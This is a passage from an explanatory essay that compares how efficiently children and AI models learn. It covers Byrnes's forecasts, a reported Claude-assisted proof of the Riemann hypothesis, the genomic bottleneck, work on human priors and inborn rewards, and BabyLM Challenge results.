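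Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive as sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. Another is the study of cause and effect in statistics, which he says remained confused for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. The suitcase and the bat are weak precedents, since few people were looking for them. Nuclear chain reactions, another of his examples, depended on new discoveries in physics. Byrnes accepts this and replies that AI may also depend on some understanding that is still missing.

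The objection's weight depends on how hard people have looked for the method. AI companies have mostly put their effort into scale. But Byrnes himself says that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns. Their failure is some evidence that the method is complicated or hard to find, but not that it doesn't exist.

Byrnes's main example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In June 2025 he pointed out that nobody had proved it, despite the million-dollar prize and lasting fame on offer. He wrote that it might just be hard to prove, and that the proof might look elegant in hindsight. He wasn't sure that billions of dollars from companies would have led to a proof.

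Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two independent groups confirmed the next day that the proof was correct. As recently as August, an unreleased version of Claude had tried the same problem and failed, though it made progress on a related question, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

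The proof strengthens Byrnes's reply in one respect. In 2025, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true or could be proved. It is now certain that a proof existed and that generations of excellent mathematicians missed it. A very valuable AI method could go undiscovered in the same way. But the long wait was a poor guide to how much longer a proof would take once people had AI to help them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

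It is too early to say whether the proof will support Byrnes's other suggestion, that hard problems can have elegant solutions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the blog thezvi, quotes Alpöge as saying that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need. Alpöge also expects others to simplify it massively. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that researchers have begun work on shorter versions.

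### Could AI find the method?

The proof is harder to reconcile with another prediction in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes expected language models to help find the new learning method only as other research tools do, in the same category as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, which no search engine or software library does.

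Byrnes could reply that mathematics is a special case. In mid-2026, before the proof, he wrote in the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that mathematicians could quickly fit language models' recent results into their existing frameworks. He compared this to learning a stranger's name. He also repeated his opinion that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models never will.

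Whether the Riemann proof is a counterexample depends on what is in it. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

A learning method is also harder to test than a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI for decades, argues in a comment quoted by thezvi that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Researchers can test sample efficiency by training a system on 100 million words and measuring how well it performs. But each attempt requires a training run, while Lean can check a step of a proof almost at once. A good score on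 a small test also doesn't show that the method would lead to general intelligence. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that skill at problems like this one doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

Forethought, a research organisation, describes another handicap in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*. When AI first matches human AI researchers, its skill will rely heavily on what people have written about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. AI would have no textbooks, blog posts or code to learn from when a new technique is discovered. Forethought expects this to slow AI research but not to stop it from accelerating.

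The Riemann proof therefore makes it more likely that AI will take a leading part in finding an efficient learner, but it doesn't show that AI can. Whether it can hardly matters for most of Byrnes's thesis. He wrote that he wasn't sure he would care even if language models discovered the method by themselves, because the dangers that concern him most begin afterwards. It matters more for his 2025 guess that the new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, because AI systems that are good at research could shorten the search.

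### The same gap, the opposite forecast

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, starts from the same difference between people and machines and puts the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from very little data, and that a large set of slowly learned skills is no substitute.

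The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated recorded human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compares it with an imaginary professional who reached that level only at 35, after playing for 16 hours a day since birth. Even with that much practice, about 23 years in total, the human learned more than 2,500 times as fast. The comparison counts every waking hour of the player's life, so it includes the time a real player would have spent learning other things before taking up the game.

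Bouchard then argues that scale can't make up the difference. Continuing the recent growth in reinforcement learning would take impossible amounts of electricity. Many skills also produce little data. For example, few psychotherapy sessions are recorded, because they are private. And in most jobs the situation keeps changing, so a system that needs thousands of times more experience than a person will always be out of date.

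Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field. The mathematics that models produced in 2026 refutes that claim, and with it the conclusion that systems which learn inefficiently can't produce new knowledge. The point about skills for which there is little data is stronger, because a proof checker can't test whether a model is a good therapist.

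In a second essay, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six basic problems that researchers must solve, along with others such as continual learning and reliability. Bouchard says it is impossible to know whether general AI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away, because nobody can predict progress in basic science. This is hard to reconcile with odds of less than one in a thousand for the next seven years, because unpredictable progress could also bring a solution early. Bouchard answers that there is no particular reason to expect the knowledge soon, or without warning. That is a fair reply to someone who is certain it will come soon, but it doesn't justify such low odds.

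Byrnes's dates have a slightly better basis, though he admits they are guesses. He notes that modern language models didn't exist before 2018 and that GPT-4 appeared five years later. This shows that a new approach can develop quickly once somebody has found it, but not how long finding it will take.

Both writers also rule out today's approach, but the gap alone doesn't justify that. Nor can the human case settle the date, because it was just as good in 1950, when Turing proposed his child machine. Measurements of how fast sample efficiency is improving would be more useful. Without giving figures for the rate, Bouchard says it has improved over the past decade, but not nearly fast enough to close the gap within the next one.

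## What do children have that today's models lack?

How soon researchers could close the gap depends partly on what causes it. One common explanation is that evolution trained the human brain long before birth. Others are that children bring useful knowledge to each new task, that inborn rewards steer them towards what is worth learning, and that they learn by acting and by talking with people. Experiments show that prior knowledge can greatly speed up learning, at least in video games. There is also good evidence that acting and talking help children learn, but nobody has shown how much of the gap they explain. The inborn-rewards explanation is still mostly a hypothesis.

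### Is evolution a kind of pretraining?

A language model starts from random numbers, while a baby is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. It can therefore seem unfair to count only what the baby takes in after birth. But nearly everything a baby inherits arrives through the genome, and the genome is small:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four types, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes.
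2. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for the leading ones, takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is about 13,000 times as much.
3. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The genome has only one bit for every 17,000 of them.

Patel makes the same argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast with a figure of 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte for each base pair, but the different figure doesn't change the conclusion.

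Only part of the 750 megabytes concerns the brain. Patel notes that 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, which would be about 7 to 15 megabytes. That count is too low because it leaves out the DNA that controls when and where each gene is active. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves about a tenth of the genome, or 75 megabytes, but much of that keeps cells alive or builds the rest of the body.

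Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls the genome's limited capacity to specify the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck". A worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses can inherit a complete list of its connections, but the human genome is too small to hold such a list. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds.

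The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, not a wiring diagram. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a short rule, but it can produce a grid of any size. More useful rules might connect neurons with one chemical marker to neurons with another. Such rules can produce elaborate behaviour without any teaching. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

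Inherited rules can also prepare an animal to learn. Rats have brain cells that become active in particular places, and these cells begin to form a map the first time a young rat explores outside the nest. The rat inherits the ability to make such a map but has to learn what is on it. By the same reasoning, a child can inherit a brain that is good at learning languages, but not the vocabulary of English. A language model's parameters contain both the skill and the vocabulary, so evolution is at best loosely comparable to pretraining.

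A trained network might still fit into a small genome if its parameters followed a pattern. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with two artificial networks. The larger one learned a task, such as reading handwritten digits. The smaller one served as a genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the larger network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the resulting connection strengths, used the small one to build a new large network, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

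For the digits, they replaced 636,010 parameters with 1,973. The large network they rebuilt from the smaller set read 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. In a simple video game, performance held up after a reduction of about 3,500 times. A small genome can evidently encode a lot of skill at a narrow task. Nobody knows whether a skill as broad as using language could be compressed as much, and for a simulated running animal they achieved only about a fivefold reduction with little loss.

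The inherited skill did not make the networks learn faster, though. When sorting photographs, they started well ahead but then improved at the same rate as networks that had started from random numbers. The inherited skill had mixed effects on learning new tasks. A network that had inherited its skill at digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that had started from random numbers. A network that had inherited its skill with photographs learned to read house numbers in a single pass through the data instead of about twenty, but copying all the parameters from the first task worked equally well.

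*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) adds that connections produced in this way stay simple as a network takes on more tasks, while directly learned ones become more complicated. Simplicity may help a network generalise, but so far this line of work has mostly improved how well networks perform at the start of training, rather than reducing how much data they need.

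### Why a small genome could still be hard to find

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can pass on, but not how much searching it took to find that information. Similarly, a safe's 20-digit combination fits on a scrap of paper, but someone guessing it might need 10^20 attempts.

Natural selection is more efficient than random guessing because each generation builds on the last. But each life contributes little information, mainly how many descendants the animal leaves. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that shapes the brain over generations, with learning as an inner loop within each lifetime. The outer loop drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals. Reproducing its results by the same method would require an enormous amount of simulated experience, even if the final program were short.

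Engineers may not have to repeat evolution's whole search. Most of it went into things an AI doesn't need, such as digestion and resistance to disease. Engineers can also find out why a design failed and fix that part, as Turing hoped they would with his child machine. The search has to succeed only once, because everyone can then copy the result. In his essay on the gap, Knoche expects that some inherited drives, such as curiosity, will be easy to rediscover, but that others depend so much on the details of human life that finding substitutes will take a lot of computing.

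Patel has another objection to the evolutionary explanation. Even if pretraining only catches up with evolution, a pretrained model should then need as little teaching as an educated adult to learn a new skill. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to provide examples and marking schemes for each new skill. Knoche answers that a good model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. That is true, but the model learns this in context, so it keeps the knowledge only while the instructions stay in the prompt. A person who learns a new tool usually still knows how to use it the next day.

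### How much does prior knowledge help?

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues ran a well-known test of human priors in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door, and they gave players no instructions. They then made versions that looked less and less familiar but kept the same layout and rules, and recruited 120 new people online for each version.

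| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Background textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on or climb | 4.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as ice creams in place of spikes | 6.1 |
| As in the third row, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 |
| As in the second row, with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 |
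| All of these cues about objects disappeared together | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the cues gone, players wandered almost at random and died about 40 times on average, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may understate the difficulty, because the people who quit would probably have taken longer.

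Most of these changes barely affected a learning program, which the researchers tested on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. The program took about as long to learn when they hid what objects meant, where they were or which surfaces would hold the player, since it had started with no knowledge of these things. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers suspect that this is because its type of network has a prior of its own, a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking patches of an image alike.

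These priors seem to explain only part of the gap. In the smaller game, with nothing hidden, people needed about 3,000 moves and the program about 4 million, or roughly 1,300 times as many. Hiding all the cues about objects slowed people elevenfold in the larger game. If it slowed them equally in the smaller one, they would still learn about 120 times as fast as the program. This estimate is rough because it combines two games. It also doesn't show that a better learning method accounts for the rest of the gap, since the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

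The players were adults, so the experiment can't show which of their priors were inborn. Babies as young as two months seem to expect objects to hold together as they move, which might be inherited or learned very early. Learned knowledge, such as that keys open doors, explains why an adult needs little data for a new game, but the adult got it from the same lifetime of experience that the argument is trying to explain. Priors from evolution reduce what is left to explain, but for learned priors we mostly still have to explain how a child learned them from so little data.

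### Giving a machine the right assumptions

If priors matter so much, a program that starts with them should learn quickly. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built one called EMPA, which starts with the idea that a game contains objects, some of which have goals, and that things happen when they touch. It learns in a cycle:

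1. It considers possible sets of rules for the game. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possibilities.
2. It favours the rules that best explain what it has seen. In symbols, P(rules | observations) is proportional to P(observations | rules) × P(rules), where the last term is the prior.
3. It looks for missing information, mainly by making kinds of object touch that it has never seen in contact.
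4. It uses the most probable rules to imagine the results of its actions, and plans how to win.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by levels completed per move. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games, and beat people on about two thirds of them. DDQN, a standard program that learns from reward alone, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where players push boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 moves, while DDQN needed 250,000 moves for the first two and never finished the rest.

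This is the strongest evidence that suitable priors can remove most of the gap on a task. But EMPA received a list of the objects, their positions and their collisions, while DDQN is designed to learn from the screen. EMPA also described possible rules in the language the games were written in, so the correct rules were always among those it could consider. And its priors were not enough by themselves, since it failed at many games when the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with mostly random moves.

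Commenting on Knoche's essay, Byrnes objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning program, so its result provides no evidence about why deep learning needs so much data. Another commenter replied that if a familiar type of algorithm can match people once it has good priors, then much of human efficiency must come from the priors. That seems right for these games, but it doesn't explain how a system could acquire such priors from pictures and sound, which is the difficult part for both babies and neural networks.

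People from the same school of thought have also built a program that copies an infant's common sense about what others want and believe. According to *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025), it passed 98% of a set of tests modelled on infant development. The tests are very simple, and Joshua Tenenbaum, whose group works on such programs, calls this a first step.

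Researchers can also build priors into an ordinary neural network. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) describes one way to do this. McCoy and Griffiths used a mathematical model of the kinds of patterns that languages are likely to have to generate many artificial languages. They then adjusted a network's starting parameters until it could learn each language quickly. The resulting network could learn new artificial patterns from a few examples. After training on real English, it handled recursion, in which one phrase contains another of the same kind, better than a standard network did.

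Shuvaev and colleagues found no such improvement in learning speed, probably because their procedure rewarded networks that performed well from the start, while McCoy and Griffiths rewarded quick learning. If evolution similarly rewarded quick learning, children could inherit an aptitude for language without inheriting any language. But McCoy and Griffiths's network improved only in some aspects of grammar on real English, far short of what a child learns, and its starting point came from a large amount of artificial practice.

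Strong priors can also be a handicap. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected nearly four times as much reward.

### Do inborn rewards tell the brain what to learn?

Evolution could also have shaped the brain's objectives. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that AI researchers have neglected this possibility. They tend to give a network one simple objective, such as predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects the brain has many specific objectives, which apply to different regions and switch on at different ages, forming a curriculum.

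He relies on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with little content. The steering system, in older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reactions and rewards. The difficult question is how inborn circuits could attach rewards to things our ancestors never encountered, such as the opinion of a famous scientist.

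Marblestone explains this with the example of a spider. Part of the steering system has its own crude form of vision and makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them, though it has no concept of a spider. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch using information from the cortex, which learns to recognise spiders and the word for them. Eventually, hearing "there's a spider on your back" is enough to cause alarm. Inborn responses to a few signs of friendliness or status could likewise grow into a concern for what particular people think, which would help a child learn from the right people.

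This account fits well with the genome's small size. Patel points out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so even a thousand of them would take up little space. The cortex needs only a compact learning rule and a pattern that repeats many times.

There is some indirect evidence from the mouse brain, where researchers cataloguing cells found far more unusual types in the steering regions than in the cortex. Marblestone expects this because inborn circuits need distinct cell types, with chemical markers that let them connect to the right partners. But those regions also control breathing, appetite and sleep, so their variety of cells doesn't show that the circuits reduce the amount of data a child needs.

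A direct test would give the same learning program the same experience with and without a set of human-like rewards, and compare the results. Curiosity rewards have helped in tests of this kind in some video games, but curiosity is only one of many drives Marblestone has in mind. For now, he mainly wants neuroscientists to map a whole mouse brain. Even Byrnes seems to attribute the gap mostly to the undiscovered learning method rather than to rewards, according to Knoche.

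### What do children gain by acting and talking?

Frank lists social input, along with inborn knowledge and the senses, as a possible explanation for the gap between children and models. Adults often simplify their speech for children, talk about things that both can see, and respond to what the child does. Pretraining gives a model none of this. Frank mentions that chatbots became much better at conversation after developers trained them on people's feedback, which hints that interaction matters. But this is weak evidence, because those models had already learned the language from an enormous corpus. He also warns that part of the gap may come from the tests, since children usually get simple tasks with plenty of help while models get complicated ones.

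In a 2003 experiment, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers play with nine-month-old American babies for about five hours in total. Afterwards, the babies could distinguish two Mandarin sounds that English speakers normally confuse. Other babies who got the same material from video or audio recordings showed no sign of having learned the difference. Both groups heard a similar amount of speech, so what a baby learns depends on more than the number of words it hears.

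In some communities, adults say little directly to toddlers, yet the children still reach the main milestones in speech at about the usual ages. They probably learn a lot by watching and overhearing other people. These cases make it harder to attribute most of the data gap between children and models to adults adapting their speech to a child.

Acting also matters for learning. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein attached pairs of kittens to a small carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and pulled the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the walkers learned to stretch out a paw before touching a surface and to avoid a steep drop, as kittens normally do. The passengers caught up within days once they could move freely. Passive vision was evidently a poor way to learn how to move, though the experiment didn't test more abstract kinds of knowledge.

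Babies choose their data long before they can walk. The MIT article describes a study in which 144 babies watched familiar cartoon animals, with a new one appearing occasionally. The babies looked longer at the new animals, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of an efficient explorer. This supports the idea that infants seek information, but the study did not measure how much less data they need as a result.

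Older children also experiment. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues have shown that preschoolers can work out which blocks set off a toy machine after only a few demonstrations. When the machine required two blocks at once, four-year-olds found the rule more easily than adults, who seemed too attached to the idea that one block would be enough. Unlike in the video games, the learners with weaker expectations did better. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) uses stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a "digital child" to explain what machines still can't do.

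Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues want to bring such findings into one theory. The institute's *Brains over Bots* (2025) summarises their view that children learn quickly because of how they use their experience rather than how much they get. As a baby learns to point, crawl and handle toys, each new ability gives it new things to learn from, and matching signals from several senses help it work out what words mean. The summary also estimates that a person would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. At the pace of the Denver families, 92,000 years comes to about 400 billion words, which is close to the size of GPT-3's corpus and far below today's.

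*Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a framework for building future theories. The framework draws on a wide range of existing evidence, but nobody has yet turned it into a program that learns a language from a child's experience. Some researchers have tried the individual ingredients, such as images, interaction and lessons in order of difficulty, in small language models.

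### A design for a machine that learns like a child

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes combining most of these explanations in one machine. Its System A learns by observation, as babies do when they get used to the sounds of their native language. It can discover useful patterns in large amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at and has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting, as children do when they learn to walk. It learns what its actions cause, but usually needs a great many attempts.

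System A and System B could help each other. System A could predict the results of actions so that System B wouldn't have to try everything, and System B could collect the data most useful to System A. A third part, System M, would control when to watch, when to act and what to remember, using simple signals such as surprise or uncertainty. Engineers at AI companies now do this job by choosing the data and the order of training. Dupoux and colleagues write that models learn "essentially *nothing*" once they are in use, which is a slight exaggeration given in-context learning.

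Dupoux and colleagues would leave the design of System M, and the starting state of the other two systems, to a process modelled on evolution. An outer loop would choose a set of inherited settings, run a whole simulated life in which the machine learns, score the result and adjust the settings. Each life gives the outer loop only one data point, so they expect it to need millions of lives, each with millions of observations, or at least a trillion observations in total. The search for the machine's design would therefore use up much of the data that the machine saved by needing less during its own life. They call the proposal a tentative blueprint, and think that machines able to learn this independently across many areas are "probably decades away".

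## What does a language model learn from a child's number of words?

A simpler experiment is to give an ordinary language model as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge. The best entries come close to an individual person's score on a test of everyday English grammar. But most do little better than guessing on a test of basic knowledge about the world, and models trained on this much text lag behind children in understanding conversation.

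### What the models read

The main track, called Strict, allows 100 million words, the organisers' estimate for a childhood. Strict-Small allows 10 million, which an average child in the Denver study would hear in a little over two years. Entrants don't have to simulate a child in other respects, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out, and most train on text alone. The organisers supply a corpus, whose approximate contents Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give as follows:

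| Source | Words (millions) |
|---|---|
| Conversations with young children | 29 |
| Children's stories | 26 |
| Film subtitles | 20 |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15 |
| Conversations between British speakers | 8 |
| American telephone calls | 1 |

Entrants may replace any of this with their own text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, a September 2026 survey of this research, the 2024 winner, which is the best-known result, took only a third of its words from the BabyLM corpus. Another third came from web pages chosen for their educational value, and the rest from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like passages. Much more heavily trained language models wrote those passages and helped choose the web pages. The winner kept to the word limit, but no child gets that help, so its result is weaker evidence that a child's experience is enough.

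The limit of about ten passes through the text dates from 2025. Before that, entrants could repeat it as often as they liked, and in 2024 more repetition brought higher scores, which favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers also thought it implausible that a child would hear every sentence dozens or hundreds of times. Entrants must now submit copies of the model from many points in its training, so that researchers can compare its progress with a child's.

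### What the tests ask

BLiMP, the main grammar test, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The pairs cover 12 areas of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

Twenty people each judged 335 of the pairs. Individuals chose the expected answer about 89% of the time, and the majority chose it 96% of the time.

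EWoK tests basic knowledge about the world in a similar way. In a typical item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one version and right in the other. The model should assign a higher probability to "The piano is right of Ali" after the left turn than after the right turn. Every sentence is grammatical, so the correct answer depends on how turning changes where things are relative to a person.

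In other tests, a model must keep track of which objects are in which box, or put an invented verb such as "veed" into the past tense. GLUE is a set of tasks such as answering questions about a passage or deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Models get some extra training for each of these tasks. The organisers tried to replace this training with instructions and examples in the prompt, but models trained on so little text show hardly any in-context learning.

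A separate set of scores measures how closely a model resembles people. For example, people read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers check whether the model assigns lower probability to the words that slow readers down. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) shows that the 2026 edition kept most of these tests and added one on everyday physical reasoning, which entrants learned about only shortly before the deadline.

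### How much grammar do they learn?

The table compares the winners' BLiMP scores with those of people and two other models. GPT-2 is an older design that the organisers train for comparison, and Llama 2 is a Meta model from 2023 with 70 billion parameters. In 2025 the two tracks had different winners, which the organisers chose by their average score across several tests.

| Learner | Words in the training corpus | BLiMP score (%) |
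|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 million | 66 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million | 80 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 100 million | 85 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million | 86 |
| AMLM Hard Decay, 2025 winner | 10 million | 71 |
| Simple Diffusion, 2025 winner | 100 million | 77 |
| Llama 2 | about 1.5 trillion | 84 |
| One person | – | 89 |
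| Majority vote | – | 96 |

The smaller GPT-BERT's score of 81% is slightly uncertain, because the retrospective gives 81% in its text but 71% in a table. For the original entry, 81% is more plausible, since ELC-BERT had already reached 80% a year earlier. The 71% may come from a version trained under the ten-pass limit, which probably also explains part of the drop in 2025. Overall results for the 2026 edition, whose workshop was due in Budapest in late October, do not seem to be out yet.

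GPT-BERT beat Llama 2 on BLiMP by only two points, and it had an advantage on the test because it can use the words on both sides of each word, while Llama 2 uses only the words before it. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how likely the scene it describes is, so even a model that has learned the grammar perfectly can give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. On GLUE, Charpentier and colleagues found that the 2025 models still scored below both people and the larger Llama model used for comparison.

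Models seem to need surprisingly little text to learn much of the grammar that BLiMP tests. In a 2021 study, a small network scored 59% after training on 1 million words, 73% after 10 million and 80% after 100 million. The first tenfold increase added 14 points and the second only 7.

### World knowledge and conversation

EWoK scores are much worse. In 2025 nearly all of them fell between about 47% and 58%, where guessing scores 50%. People get about 95% right, and the best open-weight models of 2024, trained on a trillion tokens or more, got about 80%. Noise in the test would not by itself keep so many different models so close to chance, but it may be part of the problem, since *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a study of networks that reuse their own layers, treats EWoK as one of the noisier measures.

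Unsurprisingly, facts need more text than grammar does. Nearly every present-tense English sentence gives some evidence about subject-verb agreement, while very few describe how a piano's position relative to somebody changes when they turn round. People also rarely write down what everyone already knows. A child can learn about left and right by turning round, but EWoK measures what a model can pick up from text alone, and the words a child encounters may never have contained enough of this information.

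These models are also weak at conversation. One study in the 2025 workshop tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the usual rules of cooperative talk, such as giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but still much worse than children. The models had the most trouble judging how much information was enough.

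The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 that toddlers begin to produce understandable sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas with GPT-2 and 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). GPT-2 is one of the weaker learners in the table, so the remark somewhat understates what the best recent designs can do. But a high BLiMP score does not refute it, because a model can recognise the better of two sentences without being able to write a sensible one.

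### How GPT-BERT combines two kinds of exercise

GPT-BERT takes its name from two older families of model, which learn by different exercises:

1. A GPT model predicts each word from the words before it. In "She filled the kettle to make a cup of tea", it has to guess "kettle" from "She filled the".
2. A BERT model sees the whole sentence with some words hidden, and fills the gaps. Here it can use "to make a cup of tea" as well, which makes "kettle" much easier to guess.

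A model trained to predict the next word can write, but it can't use the words that come after the one it is predicting. A model trained to fill gaps can use the words on both sides, but this is poor preparation for writing a sentence from start to finish.

A GPT model predicts a missing word at the position just before it, while a BERT model predicts it at the word's own position, which makes it awkward to train one network on both exercises. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, solved this by moving the BERT predictions one place to the left. The network then always predicts the next word, and the two exercises differ only in which other words it can use. One set of parameters can learn from both, and they found that the mixture worked better than either exercise alone.

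The organisers retrained GPT-BERT in 2025, this time on the BabyLM corpus only and with ten passes. They tried three mixtures and averaged the results of the language tests:

| Share of next-word exercises in training | Average when it sees both sides | Average when it reads left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| 50% | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| 6% | 63.0 | 57.8 |

GPT-2, trained on the same text, averaged 55.4. The exact mixture made little difference, and a small share of gap-filling worked almost as well as a large one. The first version kept most of its lead over GPT-2 when it was tested reading only from left to right, so the lead doesn't depend only on seeing the words on both sides. Some of it may come from other differences between the two networks and in how the organisers trained them. Gap-filling probably helps with a small corpus because each pass can hide different words,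 so the model can still learn from a sentence it has already seen.

### Other changes that helped

New training objectives and network designs have usually brought the largest gains. The 2025 Strict-Small winner more often hides words that the model predicts poorly. The Strict winner hides varying amounts of the text, from a little to nearly all of it, and learns to restore the missing text.

These newer designs beat GPT-BERT by only a little or not at all, though. The Strict-Small winner averaged 58.3 on the language tests, one point above the best retrained GPT-BERT. In Strict, the winner averaged 58.4, well below the 63.0 of a GPT-BERT that the organisers had entered for comparison and that wasn't eligible to win.

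How a program splits words into tokens also matters. In one 2025 study, splitting words at meaningful boundaries, as in "un-learn-able", improved EWoK scores by about 20% and the tracking of objects in boxes by about 40%, even though the text contained no extra facts about the world. Some of the weakness on EWoK may therefore come from how models process text rather than from a shortage of words, but EWoK is a noisy test, so the gain needs to be replicated.

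### Lessons in order, pictures and teachers

Ideas borrowed from childhood have done less well. The most popular is curriculum learning, which starts with easy text and moves on to harder text. Entrants have ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, without consistent gains. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* mentions one exception from 2024, by Suchir Salhan and colleagues, who did not rank the text by sentence difficulty.

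The attempts so far are enough to cast doubt on the simple theory that putting easy sentences first helps this kind of network. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a learner benefits from material suited to its current abilities. In 2025, several teams selected training text based on the model's current state, for example by choosing text it was unsure about, and this worked better than an order fixed in advance. Parents also adjust to what a child can already do, and the control system that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose for their learning machine would do something similar.

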